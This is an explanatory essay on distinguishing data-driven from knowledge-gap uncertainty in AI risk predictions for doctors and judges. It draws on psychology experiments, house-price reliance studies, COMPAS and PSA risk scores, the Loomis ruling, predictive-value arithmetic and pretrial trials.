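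### Matching the response to the uncertainty

Anna's 60% is already precise, so her doctor can plan for that risk, perhaps by enrolling her in the follow-up programme and explaining which symptoms mean she should come back early. For Ben, the doctor might first ring a hospital that treats many patients like him. If nobody there can help, she could disregard the 60% and rely on her own examination.

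A bail court could make a similar distinction. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% estimated risk of missing a court date. The first resembles thousands of people in the training data, so the judge could release her with text-message reminders and help with transport. The second has just arrived from abroad, and the data include hardly anyone like him. A court officer could ask a neighbouring court how often such defendants miss court dates, or the judge could disregard the score and decide based on what the two sides present.

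Researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty calls for which action. Hekler and Buettner link further enquiry to epistemic uncertainty, while Bakumenko and colleagues link it to aleatoric uncertainty. Both can be right, since the blood test could help with Anna and the call to another hospital could help with Ben.

Naming the kind of uncertainty might also help to assign responsibility when something goes wrong. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) discuss AI systems that prescribe drugs and pass doubtful cases to a clinician. If the case was ambiguous, they think responsibility for a bad outcome rests more naturally with the clinician who made the final choice. If the system had too little information about such patients, they would place more of the responsibility on the developer.

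All of this assumes that the software can separate the two kinds, which many current methods do poorly, and that people respond differently once they know which kind they face.

### How people treat the knowable and the random

Psychologists have found that people make the distinction without being taught it. Fox and Ülkümen's *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (2011) opens with the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. President Obama put the odds that bin Laden was there at 55 to 45, although the fact was already settled. Whether the raid would succeed depended partly on luck.

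Even young children seem to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. In an experiment by Robinson and colleagues, children aged four to six placed trays under coloured doors to show which colour of block they expected from a bag. Most put a tray under each door if the experimenter had not yet drawn the block, but most chose one door if the experimenter had drawn it and kept it hidden. Adults tend to say "I'm 90% sure" about facts they might have wrong and "there's a 90% chance" about events that could go either way.

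Fox and Ülkümen predict that people who see an outcome as knowable will search for patterns, causes and facts, while people who see it as random will settle for learning how often each result occurs. *Investor Behavior Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* reports that investors who thought the stock market was more knowable were more likely to seek expert guidance and responded more to available information. If doctors behave similarly, telling them that Ben's uncertainty comes from missing knowledge should prompt them to make the enquiry.

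A second line of research predicts instead that people will avoid unknown odds. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. The first has 50 of each colour, and the second has an unknown mixture. People can win a prize by guessing the colour of a ball drawn at random, and most prefer the first urn whichever colour they bet on. Anna's 60% is like the first urn and Ben's is like the second, so people may be less willing to act on Ben's.

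Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum (2021), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that people dislike betting on their own ignorance only when the answer seems knowable. They compared three bets: on a single draw from a bag with a known mixture of colours, on a single draw from a bag with an unknown mixture, and on which colour was in the majority in the unknown bag. The third bet involves no luck, because the contents of the bag settle the answer. Of 200 people recruited online, 71% preferred a draw from the known bag to a draw from the unknown one. Among those who consistently preferred the known bag, 65% would rather bet on a draw from the unknown bag than on its majority colour. In a repeat with 567 German students and real prizes, that figure was 56%. Describing the same prospect as more knowable or more random also changed how attractive it was.

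One explanation is that people who lose a bet through ignorance can be blamed for not knowing better, while those who lose through bad luck have an excuse. A judge might therefore be more reluctant to release a defendant when the screen shows a gap in the model's knowledge than when it shows that the outcome is unpredictable, even if the risk is the same. However, these experiments concern a person's own ignorance. A doctor who knows Ben's illness well may be happy to rely on her own judgment when the model lacks knowledge.

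The kind of uncertainty can also change how people judge a range. In *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, Rude, Fox and Hershfield asked 199 people to rate others who had estimated the total score of a basketball game. Participants preferred narrower estimates when the game had already taken place, but ranges that were neither very narrow nor very wide when the game was that evening. People may therefore find a model less credible if they are told that its wide interval reflects missing knowledge than if they are told that it reflects chance.

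### Two experiments with house prices

Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested directly whether the distinction changes how far people rely on a model. Participants estimated the price of an American house from four facts, such as its living space and the number of bedrooms. They then saw a price range from a simulated AI system and could revise their estimate. The team measured reliance by the *weight of advice*:

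weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (midpoint of the AI's range − first estimate).

Suppose someone first estimates $300,000, and the AI gives a range of $380,000 to $420,000, with a midpoint of $400,000. A final estimate of $350,000 gives a weight of 0.5, because the person has moved halfway to the midpoint. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted the midpoint. The team excluded answers with weights below 0 or above 1.2.

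In the first experiment, 80 members of the public each priced 12 houses after passing a test on a short tutorial. The predicted price ranges varied in width, from 3% to 90% either side of the midpoint. Half the participants were told that the range reflected "data uncertainty", the team's plain term for aleatoric uncertainty, and half that it reflected "knowledge uncertainty", their term for epistemic uncertainty.

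People relied less on the advice as its uncertainty rose (a coefficient of −0.338). The estimated gap between the two label groups at zero uncertainty was not significant (−0.003, p = 0.95; a p-value below 0.05 conventionally counts as evidence of an effect), but at that point there is no uncertainty to label. A better test is whether reliance fell faster under one label as uncertainty grew. It fell about 50% faster under the "knowledge" label (an extra −0.170, p = 0.08). The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −0.36 to 0.02, so the label may have had no effect or may have doubled the decline.

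These estimates apply to people whose first guess was outside the AI's range. People whose guess was inside it moved much less towards the midpoint, and the amount of uncertainty made little difference for them. They seem to have taken the range as confirmation of their guess, although a very wide range would include almost any guess.

In the second experiment, another 80 participants each priced 16 houses. All of them learned about both kinds of uncertainty and saw the AI's range. Half also saw a separate rating for each kind, from "very low" to "very high". The average weight of advice was 0.475 with the range alone and 0.446 with the ratings added, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.315).

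Among people who saw the split display, reliance fell by similar amounts for both kinds of uncertainty. The table shows the change in the weight of advice compared with a rating of "very low", again for people whose first guess was outside the range.

| Rating | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.134 | −0.033 |
| High | −0.217 | −0.179 |
| Very high | −0.267 | −0.244 |

None of the differences between the two columns was statistically significant. When both ratings were "very high", the median weight was 0, so at least half of the answers made no use of the advice.

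In an exploratory analysis, people who saw the split display rejected the advice outright more often when either uncertainty rating was high or very high. The evidence was somewhat stronger for aleatoric uncertainty (p = 0.026) than for epistemic (p = 0.053). Holstein and colleagues suggest that the display made people more critical of the advice, but they didn't examine whether people's estimates became more accurate.

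### Whether the participants should have treated the two alike

More rejection isn't necessarily better judgement, because aleatoric uncertainty alone is a poor reason to reject advice. Suppose a participant's idea of the typical price for a certain kind of house is usually off by $60,000, and the model's is off by $20,000. If their errors are independent, the best weight to put on the model is

60² / (60² + 20²) = 0.9.

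If houses of this kind sell for very different prices, both estimates of the sale price become less accurate, but the model's is still the better guide to the typical price, and the best weight on it is still 0.9. If the model was instead trained on few such houses, so that its error in estimating the typical price rises to $60,000, the best weight falls to 0.5. The same reasoning applies to a doctor who combines the model's risk estimate with her own, based on the patients she remembers.

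The simulated advice in the second experiment worked in much the same way. The team made the midpoint less accurate, on average, as epistemic uncertainty rose, but not as aleatoric uncertainty rose. Participants would therefore have done better to discount the advice mainly for epistemic uncertainty, but they discounted it about equally for both. In the first experiment, the midpoint was further from the true price whenever uncertainty was greater, whichever kind it was labelled, so it was reasonable to treat the two labels alike.

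The results are evidence that a split display does not improve reliance by itself. Participants had passed a tutorial that few busy doctors would complete, so a lack of explanation probably doesn't account for the result. But with only 40 people in each group, the experiments could have missed a moderate effect. The participants were not experts, a wrong price harmed nobody, and the advice varied the two kinds of uncertainty independently, whereas in real models they often rise together.

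A more serious limitation is that participants could only choose how much to rely on the advice. They couldn't visit the house, ask for another valuation or look up recent sales nearby. The main practical reason to name the kind of uncertainty would be to help people choose between such enquiries, and neither experiment tested whether it does.

Holstein and colleagues suggest showing epistemic uncertainty alone in some medical settings, for example when a model is applied to a rare disease, so that doctors notice the gap in what it has learned. This is plausible, but their evidence is the faster decline under the "knowledge" label, which may have been due to chance.

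### What clinicians say they want

There seems to be no published experiment that showed clinicians the two kinds of uncertainty separately and recorded their decisions, and there is probably none with judges either. There is little evidence even for uncertainty as a whole. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) cites a systematic review which concluded that researchers had largely not investigated the benefits of uncertainty estimates when clinicians work with AI.

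The closest evidence is the survey by LaRocco and colleagues of 136 American clinicians who can prescribe drugs. It described an AI system that had passed them a case because its confidence was low. In one scenario, this was because several drugs were defensible and the evidence didn't clearly favour any of them. In the other, it was because the training data contained few patients like the one in the case. The survey didn't use the words "aleatoric" or "epistemic".

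About 60% said the two scenarios required fundamentally different approaches, 10% saw minor differences, and 23% would treat both the same. Their preferences for what the screen should show also differed.

| Preferred display | Several defensible drugs | Few similar patients |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options with confidence values | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Patient's clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |

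LaRocco and colleagues would hide the AI's recommendation in the second scenario, because clinicians might follow it even though the system has no sound basis for it. Fewer than half of the clinicians chose that option, and some asked for both displays.

The survey shows that clinicians find the distinction meaningful, but it only records what they say they want. Most of them came from a single university-associated hospital system. The uncertainty in the first scenario isn't purely aleatoric, since a trial comparing the drugs might show which is best. The clinicians may have been distinguishing between what nobody knows and what is missing from this particular model. Fox and colleagues describe research in which people made a similar distinction and would pay more to bet on which of two apples had more seeds when nobody knew the answer than when someone else had already counted them.

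LaRocco and colleagues' survey also gave a reason for the uncertainty, such as "the patient's profile is rarely represented in its training data", while Holstein and colleagues' second house-price experiment gave two ratings. A reason may be easier to act on, because it suggests whom to ask or what to check. Researchers could test this by giving doctors patients like Anna and Ben, both with a 60% risk. The doctors could act at once, order a blood test, ring another hospital or set the figure aside. One group would see only the 60%, another would see two ratings, and a third would see a sentence giving the reason. The distinction would be useful if it led more doctors to order the blood test for Anna and ring another hospital about Ben.

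## What judges are told about risk scores and what they do with them

Most American judges who use a risk tool never see a percentage. A COMPAS report shows three bars, for pretrial misconduct, any reoffending and violent reoffending, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk Assessment*, a sample report from 2006, has the words "low", "medium" and "high" above the bars. The usual cut-offs are 1 to 4 for low, 5 to 7 for medium and 8 to 10 for high, according to *The Impact of Model Output Transformations on ROC*, a blog post by pmbaumgartner.

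These numbers are ranks. A score of 8 puts a defendant above about 70% of the people in the comparison group, but it is easy to mistake for an 80% risk. DCJS, New York State's criminal justice agency, studied how often people on probation were arrested again for any offence. The rate rose steadily from 9.1% for those with a score of 1 to 64.1% for those with a score of 10. It was 16.9% in the low category, 32.7% in the medium one and 53.8% in the high one. A judge elsewhere who sees only the word "high" can't tell whether it means a 54%, 30% or 80% chance of a new arrest.

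The PSA gives the judge more facts, but it doesn't give a percentage either. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the PSA's output as a printout or computer file that lists the scores, the violence flag, the nine facts behind them (the defendant's age and eight items of criminal history) and a recommendation about release. Each jurisdiction writes its own rules for turning scores into recommendations. A judge can check whether the nine facts are right, but not how often people with the same scores miss court or commit a crime.

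In 2012, Michigan's corrections department asked prosecutors, defence lawyers and court officials what COMPAS information to include in the reports that judges read before sentencing. They couldn't reach a consensus, according to the department's *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017).

### The written warnings in Wisconsin

The leading American ruling on what judges must be told is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. All three of his COMPAS risk scores were high. The judge refused probation, citing the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a secret formula,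 that a score based on other people's records denied him an individual sentence, and that COMPAS should not take gender into account.

The court rejected all three arguments but restricted how judges may use the scores. A score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or be the deciding factor in whether the person can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must list these limits and should add five warnings.

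| Warning | What it suggests about uncertainty |
|---|---|
| The developer keeps the formula secret | The court can't check how the score weighs the facts |
| Scores identify high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk individual | This person may differ from the group |
| Some studies question whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high-risk | Errors may be more common in some groups |
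| The comparison group is national, nobody has tested the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need regular updating | The score may not fit local people |
| The developer designed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing | Nothing directly |

Only the warning about groups concerns the individual, and it doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Because it is true of everyone with a middling risk, it doesn't help a judge recognise a defendant like Ben, for whom the rate itself is in doubt. The warning about Wisconsin's population describes epistemic uncertainty, but it applies equally to every defendant in the state.

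None of the warnings includes a number. The court expected them to help judges decide how much weight to give a score, but a judge who reads that some studies "have raised questions" can't tell whether to discount a score of 9 slightly or ignore it. The case doesn't show them how to weigh a score either, because the sentencing judge said the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that he had given the score little or no weight.

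### How often a flag for violence is right

Pollanen (2026) argues in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* that judges most need to know the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of people flagged as high-risk who go on to have the predicted outcome. Pollanen shows that the PPV is likely to be low for serious violence before trial because such violence is rare. In most American jurisdictions, 2% to 5% of released defendants are arrested for a violent felony while awaiting trial.

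Suppose that 30 of 1,000 released defendants will be arrested for violence. A tool flags 12 of those 30 (40%) and 97 of the other 970 (10%). Its *likelihood ratio* is four, meaning that it is four times as likely to flag someone who will be arrested for violence as someone who won't. But only 12 of the 109 people it flags, or 11%, will be arrested for violence.

The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem. If π is the *base rate* (the share of all defendants who have the outcome), s is the share of those people whom the tool flags, and q is the share of everyone else whom it flags, then

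odds that a flag is right = π/(1 − π) × s/q.

The odds that a flag is right are the odds before anyone sees the score multiplied by the likelihood ratio. At a base rate of 3%, the starting odds are 3 to 97, or 0.031. A likelihood ratio of 4 raises them to 0.124, which is a probability of 0.124/1.124, or 11%. For a flag to be right half the time, the odds have to reach 1, which requires a likelihood ratio of 97/3, or about 32.

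| Base rate | PPV at a likelihood ratio of 4 | Likelihood ratio needed for a PPV of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 57% | 3 |
| 10% | 31% | 9 |
| 5% | 17% | 19 |
| 3% | 11% | 32 |
| 1% | 4% | 99 |

The top row is typical of arrests for any offence, so the problem is much less serious for that outcome.

The ratio of about 4 comes from public records of 4,743 people with COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS flagged 39.6% of those who were later arrested for violence and 9.2% of the others, a ratio of 4.3, with a 95% interval from 3.1 to 5.8. Of the people flagged, 47% were later arrested for violence. The base rate in these records was 17.3%, higher than the 3% to which Pollanen applies the ratio, because the records used a broader definition of violence. Pollanen's arithmetic is sound, but the ratio may not hold for a rarer and more serious outcome, and the data come from one county.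 Still, the ratio would have to be about seven times as high to reach 32, and other studies also suggest that such tools only weakly separate people who will be arrested for violence from those who won't. In a statewide test of the PSA, when one person who was later arrested for violence was compared with one who wasn't, both chosen at random, the first had the higher score only about 65% of the time.

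### Why recalibration can't raise the hit rate

A supplier might offer to recalibrate the scores, but the standard methods keep people in the same order of risk. Pollanen proves that this leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged. If each score S becomes a new score f(S), where f always rises as S rises, a person's old score is at or above a cut-off t exactly when their new score is at or above f(t). The tool therefore flags the same people as before, so s and q stay the same, and so does s/q. (A method that gives several old scores the same new value can remove some possible cut-offs, but it can't separate people any better.)

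In the example, the same 109 people would have a flag after recalibration, and the same 12 would be arrested for violence. Recalibration could still help the judge if the court replaced the flag with the recalibrated risk estimate. A calibrated tool would put these people's average risk at 11%, which few people would call "high" unprompted.

Raising the cut-off, by contrast, does change who gets flagged. A strict enough rule might reach a PPV of 50%, but it would miss most of the people it was meant to find. If it flagged only 5% of the people who would be arrested for violence, it could flag just 0.15% of the others and still reach 50%. Among 1,000 defendants, it would flag about three people, one or two of them correctly, and miss more than 28 of the 30 who would be arrested for violence.

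Heavy policing could lower the PPV further for some groups. In an invented example from Pollanen, a tool uses ten yes-or-no items of criminal history to predict violence in two groups. In each group, 3% of people will be violent, and the tool flags 62.4% of them. Among people who won't be violent, an average item applies to 15% in the first group and 35% in the second, which the police stop and arrest more often. The tool then wrongly flags 1.1% of the non-violent people in the first group and 14.8% in the second, so its PPV is 64% for the first group and 11% for the second. If heavy policing also adds items to the records of violent people, the gap in PPV narrows, but only from about sixfold to about fivefold in a variant that Pollanen works through. In Broward County, COMPAS wrongly flagged 14.2% of Black defendants and 4.9% of white defendants for violence. That difference fits Pollanen's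 mechanism but doesn't show that policing caused it.

### A label for risk reports

Pollanen proposes printing a short label beside any violence flag used in detention decisions. The label would state that the flag "does NOT mean the defendant will be violent", that it is right about one time in nine (11%), which is well below "more likely than not", and that a court would have to detain nine flagged people to prevent one violent offence.

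This label is more useful than the Wisconsin warnings because a judge can weigh a number. But every flagged defendant would get the same label, so it wouldn't help a judge distinguish Anna from Ben any better than the warnings do. It gives the rate in a group, without a range around one defendant's risk or any indication of whether rival models would agree about him.

The label also leaves out the uncertainty in its figure. Pollanen puts the likelihood ratio of current tools between 2 and 6. At a base rate of 3%, a flag would be right between 6% and 16% of the time. If the base rate could be anywhere from 2% to 5%, that range widens to 4% to 24%. A court that adopted the label would need local figures, ideally with a margin of error. The statement about detaining nine people assumes that detention would prevent the offence, so it doesn't apply to a judge choosing between levels of bail.

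Pollanen accepts the objection that no law requires a flag to be right half the time, and uses 50% only as a familiar benchmark. Federal law allows detention for dangerousness if there is "clear and convincing evidence" that no conditions of release would keep others safe. Federal judges surveyed for a 1982 article put that standard at about 75% on average. But the standard describes how sure a judge must be that the defendant is dangerous, and someone with an 11% chance of committing a violent crime might count as dangerous. In a small study by Monahan and Silver (2003), judges typically considered a 26% risk of violence enough for a short civil commitment. At a base rate of 3%, reaching even a 26% risk would take a likelihood ratio of about 11.

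A decision analyst would set the threshold by comparing the harms. Of nine flagged people, one would be arrested for violence. Detaining all nine is worthwhile only if preventing that one crime matters more than jailing the other eight needlessly. Reasonable judges could disagree about that, but they can't consider it if they see only a flag.

Another objection is that arrests are a poor measure of violence. Many violent crimes never lead to an arrest, and some people are arrested for crimes they didn't commit. The figures also leave out defendants whom judges detained, who may have been more dangerous than those released. If the true rate of violence were 6% instead of 3%, a likelihood ratio of 4 would give a PPV of 20%, and a PPV of 50% would need a ratio of about 16, still well above what current tools achieve. A higher base rate would mean that the label understated how often the flag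 is right, although Pollanen says it would make the analysis "more conservative".

Defenders of the tools can also reply that a low PPV still marks a risk well above average. In the example, 11% of flagged defendants are arrested for violence, compared with 2% of the rest. Doctors often act on similar figures. England's threshold for offering statins is a 10% risk, and in Germany's PRAIM study, fewer than one in five women called back after a mammogram had cancer. But those women had further tests, and a patient can refuse a statin. An 11% risk may justify closer supervision or a reminder to attend court, even if it doesn't justify jail.

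### The same risk in different formats

The wording of such a label matters because people respond differently to the same risk in different formats. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient from a mental hospital. Of those who read that 20 of every 100 patients like him would be violent, 41% refused, compared with only 21% of those who read that such patients had a 20% chance of being violent. The researchers think this is because "20 of every 100" brings violent people to mind and a percentage doesn't. "Once in nine times" might therefore alarm a judge more than "11%", though the statement about detaining nine people to prevent one offence would also bring eight harmless people to mind.

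Varela and colleagues (2014), in *Same Score, Different Message*, gave 211 people who had reported for jury duty a description of a sexual offender with either a low or a high score on Static-99R, a revised version of the tool that Hart, Michie and Cooke criticised. People rated the high scorer as more dangerous than the low scorer when the result was given as a category, such as "high risk", but not when it was given as a reoffending rate or a comparison with other offenders. Replacing "high" with a percentage would probably reduce exaggerated fears of people with high scores, but jurors might then miss real differences between offenders.

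Describing the same risk by a different outcome can change a decision. Scurich and John (2011) found that people deciding on a compulsory commitment generally approved it when they read that the person had a 26% probability of violence, but generally chose release when they read that the person had a 74% probability of no violence.

All three experiments used written cases, and none involved sitting judges. They tested ways of expressing a single risk estimate, so they don't show how anyone would respond to a range around it.

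### Trials of giving judges the score

Two randomised trials have tested what happens when judges see the PSA. One ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In a randomly chosen half of first hearings, the court official who set bail and the lawyers on both sides received the PSA and its recommendation. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. The table shows the results for defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity.

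| Decision | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Release without payment | 58% | 45% |
| Bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Higher bail | 23% | 25% |

The changes in decisions had no measurable effect on outcomes. New criminal activity followed in 27% of cases without the PSA and 28% with it. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities also did not differ significantly.

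Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores, so the scores gave the judge little information. Second, they estimate that about 95% of defendants would have behaved the same whatever the judge decided about bail. If that is right, even a perfect risk score could have prevented few crimes by changing bail decisions.

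The Utah trial covered 9,855 cases in four counties. Judges decided without a hearing, using the charges, the arresting officer's statement and any criminal records they chose to look up. In some cases they also had the PSA. Imai and colleagues report that judges released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they didn't have the PSA and 23.6% when they did. The judges were much stricter than the PSA. When it recommended release without cash bail, they agreed in about 20% of cases if they couldn't see the recommendation and 28% if they could. When it recommended something stricter, seeing the recommendation made almost no difference.

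The paper doesn't give a simple comparison of rearrests, but averaging its rates over all types of case gives about 16% without the PSA and 17% with it, a gap that could be due to chance. Whether the PSA improved the judges' decisions depends on how bad cash bail is compared with a new crime. The worse someone considers cash bail, the stronger the case for showing judges the PSA.

Seeing a high score made release without payment less likely in Dane County, while seeing the PSA made it more likely overall in Utah. A general warning that the PSA is uncertain could therefore have opposite effects in the two places. If Utah's judges responded by ignoring the tool, more defendants would have to pay for their release. Pollanen's label would avoid this problem because it would appear only beside a flag for violence.

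The Dane County figures also give a rough upper limit on how many decisions a warning could change there. Showing the court the PSA changed its decision about release without payment in 13 of every 100 cases with a score of 5. A warning that made the court ignore the score would reverse about that many decisions, and a milder one would reverse fewer.

These estimates may not apply to a court that uses the PSA in every case. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that the Dane County data they reanalysed came from a single judge, who saw the score only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat all defendants alike might pay little attention to information that is missing half the time. That judge might use the score more if it were available in every case, or less after seeing it fail repeatedly.

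Other evidence suggests that judges give the scores limited weight. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The review describes a pooled analysis of 22 observational studies that found small falls in imprisonment and reoffending after courts adopted risk tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence declined over time. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* attributes the tools' small effect on detention to judges frequently ignoring the recommendations.

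Results look better where a court changed its policies when it adopted risk scores. Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release* describes a study of more than 60,000 people in North Carolina. After the county adopted the PSA, fewer defendants had to pay bail, and new crime and missed court dates did not increase. But the county had also trained its judges and changed its rules, so the study can't show how much the scores contributed. Arnold Ventures also paid for the PSA's development.

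Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm when they overruled it. These judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges whose overrides led to worse decisions were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which hardly predicted misconduct. An uncertainty display might encourage both groups to overrule the tool more often, which could improve the first group's decisions but worsen the second's.

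Both PSA trials compared giving judges a score with giving them none. Judges weren't told how often the score was wrong or how much evidence supported it, so the results can't show whether such information improves decisions. A further trial could add a third group of cases in which judges see the score with a label or a range. Assigning whole courtrooms to each version would be better than assigning single cases, because a judge who has read the label once will remember it in later cases without it. Even if cases were assigned individually, detecting a rise in release from 45% to 50% among high-scoring defendants would take about 1,600 such defendants in each group, and assigning whole courtrooms would increase that number.
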